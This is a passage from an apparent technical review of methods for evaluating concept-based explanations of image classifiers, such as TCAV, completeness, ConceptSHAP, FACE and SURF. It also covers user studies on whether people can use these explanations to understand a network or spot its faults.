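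The other tests checked for false positives. In the clean network, ICON's score for the overlay stayed below 1 per cent, but the linear probe's score rose to as much as 12 per cent as the overlay became more closely correlated with melanoma in the probe dataset. The researchers also added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to pictures with the overlay, and tested it on a network that relied somewhat on the overlay. ICON's score for the timestamp was again below 1 per cent. The score based on the difference of means stayed near 9 per cent, and the score based on an ordinary CAV varied from 0.5 to 11 per cent across probe datasets.

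The list had 18 variables, so equal importance would give each one 5.6 per cent. Rane and colleagues converted each TCAV score into an importance by dividing its distance from 0.5 by 0.5. At the logits, a single CAV can score only 0 or 1, and both convert to the maximum importance, however small the sensitivity. A high value there is weak evidence that TCAV identified the timestamp or the overlay as important. The swings between datasets are a more serious problem, because the network was the same each time.

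#### Cues that the network never saw

A network cannot learn a shortcut from a cue that is absent from its training data, but it may still respond to that cue as an unfamiliar object. A dark ring might resemble the dark edge of a lesion, or cover part of the lesion that the network needs for its classification. A CAV score showing some sensitivity to the ring would then be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

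ICON's low scores do not rule out that the melanoma logit responds to the overlay. If the logit responded 0.3 times as strongly to the overlay as to melanoma, with both on the same scale, ICON would attribute only 0.6 per cent of the variance to the overlay and nearly all of it to melanoma in the most extreme probe dataset, where the two have a correlation of 0.94. At a correlation of 0.30, the lowest that Rane and colleagues tried, the overlay would get about 6 per cent. Their score was below 1 per cent there too, which is evidence against a response of that size. However, only a tenth of the melanoma pictures in that dataset had the overlay, and a rare cue can change the logit considerably where it appears while accounting for little of the variance.

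Measuring the overlay's causal concept effect in the clean network would answer the question. If the overlay consistently lowered the melanoma logit, it could make the network miss cancers even though the network had never learned the overlay as a shortcut.

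## Whether a concept set accounts for the model's output

Sensitivity scores rank only the concepts that the user tests, so one concept comes first even if none of them explains the output well. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier mostly responds to ink marks beside the lesion, and a user tests it with three features that dermatologists look for. If doctors tend to mark lesions that have irregular borders, "irregular border" may well get the highest score. The ranking would look medically sensible but would not show that the classifier responds to the ink.

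Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from enough to explain the predictions. To find out whether they are enough, the user has to test all ten together.

### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues measure how much of the network's accuracy someone could recover from the concept scores alone:

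1. *Score.* For each input, the program takes the dot product of the activation with each concept's direction and sets values below a threshold to zero. In a convolutional layer, it does this separately for each patch of the picture.
2. *Rebuild.* A small network learns to turn these scores back into a full activation. In their experiments it had one hidden layer of 500 units.
3. *Predict.* The original network's later layers classify the rebuilt activation.

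If *A*_concepts is the best accuracy that any such mapping can achieve, *A*_model the network's own accuracy and *A*_chance the accuracy of guessing, the *completeness* of the concept set is

η = (*A*_concepts − *A*_chance) / (*A*_model − *A*_chance).

Suppose the concepts recover an accuracy of 0.70, the network achieves 0.90, and guessing among ten classes gives 0.10. Completeness is then (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends calculating completeness after TCAV and labelling more concepts if it is too low.

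Completeness can reveal gaps in a concept set that scores for single concepts do not. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a network's output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Each concept is present in half the inputs, independently of the others. If there are ten concepts, someone who knows whether nine of them are present can still only guess the output, so those nine have a completeness of 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1.

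A high completeness value doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt predictions match the network's on each picture, because completeness compares only their overall accuracies. If both are right 90 per cent of the time but make their mistakes on different pictures, the completeness is 1 even though they disagree on a fifth of the pictures.

The measure also reflects correlation. Feng and colleagues analyse a single yes-or-no concept and a network with two classes, taking the network's own predictions as the target. They prove that the recoverable accuracy depends only on how common the concept is and how often the network predicts each class with and without it. Suppose half the pictures have stripes, and the network predicts "zebra" for 90 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the others. The best rule is to guess "zebra" only when there are stripes, which matches the network's prediction 85 per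 cent of the time. The figure would be the same if the network responded only to dry grass that usually accompanies the stripes.

Two different concept sets can therefore be equally complete. For example, a set containing stripes and a set containing dry grass can be equally complete if stripes and dry grass always occur together. Two sets can also describe the same part of the activation in different terms, as the pairs (P, Q) and (R, S) did in the factorisation example. The mapping can learn to convert one pair's scores into the other's, so both pairs are equally complete unless the threshold removes something, whatever names the user gives them. Yeh and colleagues add that if the concepts in a very complete set make no sense to people, the network may be using features that are hard to explain.

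### Sharing completeness among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides a set's completeness among its concepts using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. The concepts join the set one at a time, and each gets credit for the completeness it adds. A concept's share is its average credit over all possible orders.

Suppose "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.50, "dry grass" alone has 0.40, and together they have 0.75. "Striped" adds 0.50 if it joins first and 0.35 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.425. "Dry grass" adds 0.40 or 0.25, so its share is 0.325. The shares add up to the completeness of the whole set, here 0.75. With the ten odd-or-even concepts, only the last to join adds anything, and each is last equally often, so each has a share of 0.1.

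The shares still depend on the list. Suppose the user adds "banded", which has exactly the same scores as "striped". Whichever of the two is added second doesn't increase completeness, so each gets a share of 0.225. The share of "dry grass" falls only to 0.30, and it now ranks first. The ranking changes because the user has in effect entered one concept twice, while the network and its completeness stay the same. Long lists are also a practical problem, because the exact calculation needs the completeness of every subset, and 20 concepts form more than a million subsets.

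### Deleting and inserting concepts

Another way to test a concept set is to remove its concepts and see how the predictions change. According to *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021), ACE already included two such tests. One looks for the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the right prediction, and the other for the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses two step-by-step tests. *Concept deletion* removes concepts from the activation, starting with the most important, and records the network's accuracy after each step. *Concept insertion* starts from a blank activation and adds the concepts back in the same order. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

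The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve. Suppose a class has three concepts, and removing them in one explanation's order lowers accuracy from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0. The area above the curve is 0.63 of the total. If another explanation's order lowers accuracy to 0.9, 0.6 and then 0, the area is 0.33, so the first explanation scores better.

FACE finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, but adds a penalty. With *A* for the table of activations and *UW* for the version rebuilt from concepts, it minimises

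½ |*A* − *UW*|² + λ · KL(*p*, *q*).

Here *p* and *q* are the class probabilities that the network gives for the original and the rebuilt activations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty is needed because a small error in the activation can have a large effect on the prediction. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.5), its reconstruction from the concepts is (10, 0), and the zebra logit exceeds the horse logit by 8*a*₂ − 2, where *a*₂ is the activation's second coordinate. The error is only 5 per cent of the activation's length, but the probability of "zebra" against "horse" drops from 0.88 to 0.12. Bhusal and colleagues found such failures in a ResNet-34 when they took photographs it classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from concepts, and had the network classify the results. Accuracy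 for the class "train" fell to 40 per cent with CRAFT's reconstructions, while with FACE's it stayed at 100 per cent in every class they show.

FACE also reportedly beats earlier methods on the deletion and insertion tests. Its penalty gives it an advantage in the insertion test, because adding back every concept produces the rebuilt activation. A method that keeps 40 per cent accuracy with that activation can't end the test any higher. The methods also give different explanations of the network. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body.

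#### What removal does to the activation

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two objections to deletion tests. The first, which also applies to Harding's test of use, is that setting a concept's amount to zero may leave traces of the concept elsewhere in the activation or disturb other concepts. Researchers have deleted concepts by greying out pixels, painting over them, setting weights to zero or setting concept amounts to zero, and these methods may give different results.

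The second problem is that removal, like the long steps in RCAV, can push activations outside the range that the network normally meets. Suppose the amount of a concept is between 3 and 5 in every real photograph. Training has shaped how the later layers respond to values in that range, but has done little to shape how they respond to zero. If accuracy collapses when the amount is set to zero, the cause may be the unusual activation rather than the loss of the concept. Kumar and Ahuja also cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations built from such inputs hid an undesirable feature the model was using.

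The second objection is weaker for FACE, which usually works on the last layer before the logits. Only a weighted sum follows that layer, so deleting a concept changes each logit by a predictable amount. The objection is serious for earlier layers, which are followed by much more nonlinear processing.

### Complex and simple surrogates

A surrogate is meant to reproduce the network's output from the concepts in an unaltered picture, so nothing has to be deleted. Completeness uses a surrogate made up of the small trained network and the original later layers. Kumar and Ahuja argue that such surrogates are too complex. A user sees a few weighted concepts, such as "striped 0.6, mane 0.3", which are supposed to explain how the network reached "zebra". If a million trained parameters connect the concepts to the output, the user has not seen most of the computation behind the explanation's high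 score.

They also criticize earlier surrogates for not using the displayed weights, which means that wrong weights don't lower the score. Another criticism is that the accompanying measures mainly assess one class, either the correct one or the one with the highest score, and neglect errors in the others.

Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), does only what a reader could do with the explanation. For each class, it multiplies the amount of each concept by its weight and adds up the products:

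predicted logit = Σ weight × amount.

Suppose an explanation for "zebra" gives stripes an amount of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and the mane an amount of 2 and a weight of 1. The predicted logit is 4, so if the network's logit is 9, the error is 5. SURF averages these errors over all classes and inputs. It also converts the logits into probabilities and calculates how much probability the explanation misplaces relative to the network. If the network gives zebra, horse and taxi probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the explanation gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, this second error is 0.3.

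#### A check with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja compared measures by building explanations of known quality for a ResNet-50 that classifies pictures into 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation used the network's own weights for each class as that class's single concept. They then replaced the importance weights with random numbers, and after that the concepts as well.

SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.86 when the weights were random and 0.88 when everything was random. A measure from ICE, an earlier factorisation method, gave a perfect result even with random weights because it ignores the weights. The surrogate from Yeh and colleagues did worst. With its usual training, it matched the network's top class for 9 per cent of pictures when the explanation was perfect and 98 per cent when it was random.

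The 9 per cent result looks like a failure of training rather than a flaw in the definition of completeness, which refers to the best possible mapping. A mapping that reproduces the network exactly should exist here, because the activation contains far more numbers than there are classes. The 98 per cent result is more damaging, because it shows that a high score does not establish that the concepts mean anything. Random directions still carry information about the activation, and a flexible surrogate can learn to extract it.

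#### How discovery methods fared

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. Besides CRAFT, ICE, sparse autoencoders and the discovery method that accompanies ConceptSHAP, they included CDISCO, which uses another kind of factorisation, and MCD, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one. HU-MCD is a version of MCD that starts from segments of pictures. These are the results for the ResNet-50, with the fully random explanation for comparison:

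| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.88 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.88 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Four of them had slightly higher logit error than the random explanation, even though it used only one concept per class. Five of the seven matched the model's top class more than 90 per cent of the time, so comparing only the top class would have made the methods look much better.

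Part of the error comes from reading the weights in a way their inventors did not intend. ICE weights its concepts by TCAV scores, which count how often sensitivity to a concept is positive, and CRAFT's weights measure how much the output varies with each concept. Neither is in units of logits, so there is no reason to expect the products of weight and amount to add up to a logit. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the weights themselves, using the network's last layer, which puts them in logits. But the difference in units can't explain all of the error, because the order in which CRAFT's explanation ranked the classes had a correlation of only 0.07 with the network's order. A user who sees weights beside concepts may also well read them as contributions to the output.

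A supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that the sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other classifiers, but its probability error on one of them was 0.57. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's answer by 3.7 years on average, while the network itself was wrong by 5.1 years.

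As concepts were added, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both then levelled off. MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew, although HU-MCD had done better in an earlier deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that many methods do badly because they learn each class's concepts only from pictures of that class. A concept learned from zebras may be of little use for predicting how low the zebra logit should be for a taxi.

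SURF applies only to the last layer, and it does not measure whether people can understand the concepts. The explanation with a perfect score consisted of the network's own weights, from which a user would learn nothing about stripes.

### The smallest sufficient sets

A user could look for the fewest concepts that are enough for a prediction instead of weighting every concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of minimal set. An *abductive explanation* is a set that preserves the prediction when every other concept on the list is erased. A *contrastive explanation* is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. In both cases, no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

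Suppose a network predicts "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both sea and a hull, and a picture has all three. Either condition is enough for the prediction, so the abductive explanations are {harbour} and {sea, hull}. Changing the prediction requires removing the harbour and either the sea or the hull, so the contrastive explanations are {harbour, sea} and {harbour, hull}. A single ranking of the three concepts would not show that there are two separate ways to reach the prediction.

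Under the strict definition, an abductive explanation must preserve the network's prediction for every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible to check for a list of 300. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, so they only need to check the prediction once, with all the other concepts erased. They report evidence for this assumption, but it could fail. For example, if stripes alone give "zebra" and stripes with a saddle give "horse", the single check would accept {stripes} and miss the effect of the saddle.

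One study tested CLIP, a ResNet18 and VGG19 networks on everyday pictures and satellite images, with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. The direction for each concept came from CLIP's encoding of captions, and a linear mapping connected CLIP's activations to those of the other networks. One search found an average of 548 abductive explanations for each picture of a car that the ResNet18 recognised. For satellite pictures of lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture, the average was over 10,000. However, ten or fewer explanations were usually enough to cover every picture that a network had classified in the same way, and explanations with one or two concepts applied to more pictures than those with more concepts.

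The number of explanations depended heavily on how the program erased concepts. For the same cars, one erasure method gave 548 explanations, another gave 92, and a third found none in the time allowed. One of the methods altered the VGG19 activations so much that the prediction often changed before the method had erased any concepts, so the researchers stopped using it for the VGG19 networks.

Some of the most widely shared explanations were strange. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were each sufficient for CLIP to recognise fields of annual crops in satellite images. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as possible signs of spurious reasoning, but CLIP's direction for "fairy" may simply overlap with the direction for something visible in fields. They acknowledge that the mapping between networks may explain why VGG19 had more implausible explanations than the other networks.

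"Sufficient" also has a limited meaning here, because the team's own erasure method removes only the part of the activation that lies along the listed concepts. If the network recognises crops by a texture that no listed concept describes, that texture remains after every erasure. "Fairy" could then pass the test even though most of the evidence for the prediction lies outside the list. Completeness would reveal this gap more directly, because it discards whatever the concept scores don't capture.

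### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts are to be expected. They analyse eight criteria for explanations that score or select input features. The paper does not cover concept explanations, but several of the criteria involve the same kinds of deletion and insertion.

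In the main example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. One explanation selects features 2 and 3, and another selects features 3 and 4. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when only the selected features remain, so a smaller drop is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the selected features are removed, so a larger drop is better.

| Selected features | Score with only these | Sufficiency | Score without these | Comprehensiveness |
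|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The first explanation is more faithful by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness. A third explanation gives the exact drop in the score when each feature alone is removed (12, 3, 2 and 1). It is perfectly faithful by the *infidelity* criterion, which compares predicted with actual changes in the score. But its top two features, 1 and 2, do worse than either other selection on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

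There is no measurement error in this example, and more data would not settle which explanation is best. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" means only that an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, and leaves the claim itself open. Before calling an explanation faithful, a user has to specify three things:

- *The claim.* "Striped and mane explain this zebra" could mean that the two concepts are enough for the prediction, that the prediction would fail without them, or that their weights predict how the logit changes.
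- *The comparisons.* The user must choose which altered inputs count as tests, and what takes the place of a concept that is removed.
- *The summary.* The user must decide how to combine the results, for example as an average over all comparisons or as a correlation between predicted and actual changes.

Shanklin and colleagues think that the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise a model's risk score by 4 only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP also uses, split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use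 would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

An applicant who wants to find a consequential error in their record would therefore do better with a test that changes one factor at a time. That test fails in the opposite case, where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they account for the whole penalty.

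## What people conclude from concept explanations

People can use a concept explanation only if they understand it correctly. Researchers have tested this understanding by asking whether people can recognise a concept, predict the network's output, notice a fault in the network, or make better decisions. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, someone may recognise that ten pictures all show stripes but be unable to predict the network's output for a picture of a striped sofa.

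### Recognising and naming a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues found that people often disagree about what to call a group of image pieces. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set volunteers the easier task of rating how interpretable a concept was from 1 to 5. The paper's image classifier, also called FaCT, has sparse autoencoders built into it, so each logit is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions. For each concept, the 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated it most, usually with a map of the pixels responsible. The researchers drew 200 of FaCT's concepts at random from an early and a late layer, and compared them with 60 single channels of the underlying network. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher in both layers.

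To test the maps, the researchers showed each FaCT concept to one group with the maps and to another without them. The maps raised the average rating by about half a point for early-layer concepts. They helped most with concepts such as "background", which is hard to guess from whole photographs, but the plot of this effect covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without the maps. About four people rated each version, so some of those low ratings were probably due to chance, and a second group might have rated those concepts higher even without the maps.

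Volunteers in this experiment didn't have to name the concepts, and the instructions gave an example of a clear concept that is hard to put into words. The ratings mostly reflected how similar the images looked. An automatic measure of the similarity between the highlighted regions correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. People can agree that pictures look alike and still describe the likeness differently. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a program to match concepts to common English words and picked the best of its top three suggestions, they got "flexible" for a concept they call "limbs" and "rugby" for one they call "person with shirt".

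Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked people both to name concepts and to judge a system by them. Her 33 participants looked at 60 photographs of people near railway tracks. They read that an AI system had classified each scene as dangerous or not dangerous, and saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the system had recognised. There was no real system, and Müller chose all the snippets herself. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done its job. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the five kinds of concept looked like this, with the average ratings across all photographs:

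| Concept | What the snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | people on the tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking on, beside or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans, for example | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions. Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as precise concepts and better than wrong actions. A system that responds to where people are, regardless of what they are doing, is arguably better at identifying the danger. Participants may have been right not to mind a wrong action, since standing on the tracks is as dangerous as walking on them. But by the same reasoning, they had no reason to rate generalisations lower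 than precise concepts.

The participants' names for the concepts suggest that they mostly looked for what they expected to matter. Over 90 per cent of the labels for precise concepts mentioned where the people were in relation to the tracks. The snippets for irrelevant concepts shared only a surface feature, such as an item of clothing, and just 42 per cent of the labels for these concepts mentioned such features. Some participants wrote only "person". Müller excluded the labels of two participants who had described the photograph instead of the snippets. Anyone who runs ACE and then names a group of image pieces could make similar mistakes, and the network's user would see only the name.

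### Predicting the network's output

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had shown how much explanations depend on the probe dataset, also tested how many concepts people can handle. Their explanations gave each concept a weight, and the weights of the concepts in a picture added up to a score for the class. The explanation for one photograph of a bedroom used 37 concepts, including "bed" at +4.2, "coffee table" at −1.5 and "sky" at +1.3.

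Most of the 125 online workers in one study knew little about machine learning. Each worker saw ten images and ticked the concepts present from a list of 8, 16 or 32. As they ticked, the screen updated the scores of four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per image | Correct class |
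|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, so both kinds of explanation helped. The concepts had little advantage over the examples, and the results varied widely. If each group had about 31 people, the 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and the examples would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points.

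The last column also reports different measures for the two kinds of explanation. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues report the class that scored highest given the concepts people ticked, not the class people chose. They used only images for which ticking the correct concepts would give the right class, so all the errors in these groups come from missing a concept or ticking one that was absent. The experiment shows that people often fail to recognise concepts in a picture, but not whether they understood the weights, because the program calculated the scores.

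In the second part, the workers chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each one accounted for. Most (82 per cent) preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is an upper limit. This limit rests mainly on preferences and the time people needed, since the share of correct classes hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The researchers add that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list to gain accuracy.

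A list of concepts short enough for people to use may leave out the one they most need to know about. Even the 30 concepts in Rane and colleagues' brain-scan example left part of the prediction unexplained.

### Detecting a fault

The most thorough test of whether explanations expose a faulty network is *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim of the TCAV paper. The team used hand X-rays, from which the network estimates a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag like those hospitals add, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on pictures of children who had not reached puberty.

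They then checked that the networks had learned the cue. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that a network had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the network switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class. Because this test measures reliance on the cue directly, they knew the right explanation in advance.

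#### Scores for known and unknown cues

Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV on the hand X-rays and the dog pictures. For the hands, the concepts were areas that radiologists examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and a radiologist marked them in 325 images. For the dogs, the concepts were features such as floppy ears and a single colour. Online workers judged these from one picture of each breed, and the researchers applied the answers to the whole breed. The CAV for "floppy ears" may therefore partly represent the breeds that have them.

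When the researchers included the cue among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. To imitate a user who doesn't know about the cue, they then compared only the scores of the ordinary concepts in the faulty and sound networks. A statistical test found no difference for any of the three cues. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but the way TCAV scores are calculated gives a good reason to expect this result.

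Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, *a*₁ for wrist development and *a*₂ for the tag. The logit for "before puberty" is 3*a*₁ in the sound network and 0.3*a*₁ + 10*a*₂ in the faulty one.

| Concept | CAV | Sensitivity, sound network | Sensitivity, faulty network | TCAV score, sound | TCAV score, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Tag | (0, 1) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

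The faulty network has almost stopped using the wrist, but the score for "wrist" is the same in both networks. Only the score for "tag" reveals the fault, so the user has to think of testing for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues add that the user must test the tag against the right class. A tag that makes the network predict "before puberty" may have no positive influence on "late puberty".

Automatic discovery doesn't require the user to suspect anything, so the researchers tried the first step of ACE, which cuts each picture into pieces. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures they tested and worked poorly for the stripes and the blur. A quarter of the pictures might still be enough for ACE to form a group of tags, because it pools pieces from many pictures, but the researchers did not test the later steps. Blur is harder because it affects the whole background, so no single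 piece contains it, and a person looking at the pieces might not notice it.

#### People with and without a warning

In the second half of the project, 200 people assessed a dog-breed classifier. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive a warning about possible spurious cues. The participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with TCAV scores, a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, or a ranking of the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. They rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The paper calls the participants practitioners, but only 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

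The table gives the median ratings. The faulty model should have a low rating and the sound model a high one.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning. This may be slightly too harsh, because people without a warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 when they saw TCAV scores and 4 when they saw no explanation. The scores may have made people doubt the model somewhat, though not enough to reject it. The medians are a coarse measure. With a warning and no explanation, people rated the faulty model higher than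 the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

The result for TCAV with a warning is the best evidence that people can use concept scores to find a fault, but it applies to visible cues. The warning also accounted for part of the result, since people who were warned rated even the sound model only 3 when they saw TCAV scores. A user who already suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag could test this more directly by adding the tag to some pictures and checking whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to sort their networks.

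#### Discovered concepts against a simple baseline

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) describes a similar test for concepts that an algorithm discovers. The researchers generated pictures of abstract figures, so they knew which attributes were relevant, and included difficulties found in real photographs, such as features that overlap in space. They compared a baseline that used only the model's outputs with discovered concepts and with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to alter the prediction. Neither kind of explanation did significantly better than the baseline. Users had trouble interpreting the discovered concepts and could not identify the relevant attributes.

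Overlapping features may be part of the reason. A cut-out piece of a picture shows the shape, colour and position of its contents all at once, so a viewer can't tell which of these the network responds to. The comparison also shows why a study needs a good baseline. If researchers had compared the concepts only with guessing, they might have credited the explanation with some success that people could have achieved by looking at pictures and predictions alone.

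*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, a review by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), includes a more encouraging experiment. The model predicted classes from concepts, some of which occurred together in training but not afterwards. People looked at sample pictures and the model's predictions, then chose concepts to remove. The model then did better than after random removal, and only slightly worse than after automatic corrections. These people had an advantage over a TCAV user with no warning, because they knew they were looking for a misleading concept and could choose from the concepts the model used for its predictions.

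### Making better decisions

Furby and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people worked on a task with help from a concept bottleneck model. Most participants could see the predicted concepts, and many could also change them with sliders and watch the model's suggestion update. TCAV doesn't let people adjust concepts this way, so the results apply to it only as far as both methods show people named concepts with numbers.

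#### Experts

Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures as melanoma or as seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten pictures correctly. Both groups of experts had concepts and sliders, and one group also had saliency maps.

The experts were right 78.3 per cent of the time. Every group had both the model and the concepts, so this figure doesn't show whether the concepts helped. The group with saliency maps did better than the group without them (81.7 against 75.0 per cent), but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

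Furby and colleagues see signs that the experts trusted the model too much. When the experts did not use the sliders, they agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time, although it was right for only 70 per cent of the pictures. But the experts chose when to use the sliders. If they used them mostly when the model's suggestion looked wrong, the model was probably right more than 70 per cent of the time in the remaining cases, and it would have been reasonable to agree with it often.

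The sliders also let the experts check how the concepts affected the diagnosis. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the suggested diagnosis. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than people would. An expert who saw "scale" among the predicted concepts might therefore have been wrong to assume that the model used it as a dermatologist would.

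#### Blackjack players

The larger experiment had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack. The model recognised concepts such as the total value of the player's cards, then suggested a move. Half the players had a model that was right 98.9 per cent of the time. The others had one that was right 81.3 per cent of the time, because its training pictures had shown aces and sevens in a different style. An independent strategy guide determined the best moves. Players in four of the eight groups made this share of correct moves:

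| Help from the model | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The difference between having concepts and not having them has a p-value of 0.042 in a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08, and Furby and colleagues made many comparisons, so this is weak evidence for a benefit. Their abstract reports no significant increase in accuracy. Adding sliders did not produce a significant improvement either, and fewer than half of the players who had sliders used them.

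People who used the sliders agreed with the model more often afterwards, and Furby and colleagues warn that this can lead to too much trust. Players with the accurate model could hardly do any harm by following its original suggestion, but they could change a correct reading of the cards and then follow the new, worse suggestion. The model's accuracy fell as these players made more changes. Some of them were probably only exploring how the model works, which is sensible, but it is a bad time to follow the model's suggestions.

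### Misreading the number

None of these experiments asked people what a TCAV score of 0.7 means. The score is a share of inputs, but a likely mistake is to read it as "stripes account for 70 per cent of the decision". The scores of several concepts don't have to add up to 1. In the basketball example from Schrouff and colleagues, four concepts each had a score of 1, so the scores can't be shares of the decision.

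Users can easily mistake a TCAV score for a concept's share of the logit, because other concept explanations do contain such shares. In FaCT, where the contributions add up to the logit, the concept "yellow" accounts for 4.3 per cent of the logit for one school bus. A user who has learned to read that number correctly could well read a TCAV score the same way. This argument is based on how similar the numbers look, and the experiments described here do not show how often people make the mistake.

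A second misreading is to treat a statistically significant score as an important one. With enough runs, even an average score barely above neutral can pass the significance test. In published work, Li treats the concepts that pass the test as useful to the network for identifying zebras. This one example doesn't show how common the mistake is among users, and the conclusion about stripes may still be true, but the test result alone doesn't support it.

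#### A familiar name as confirmation

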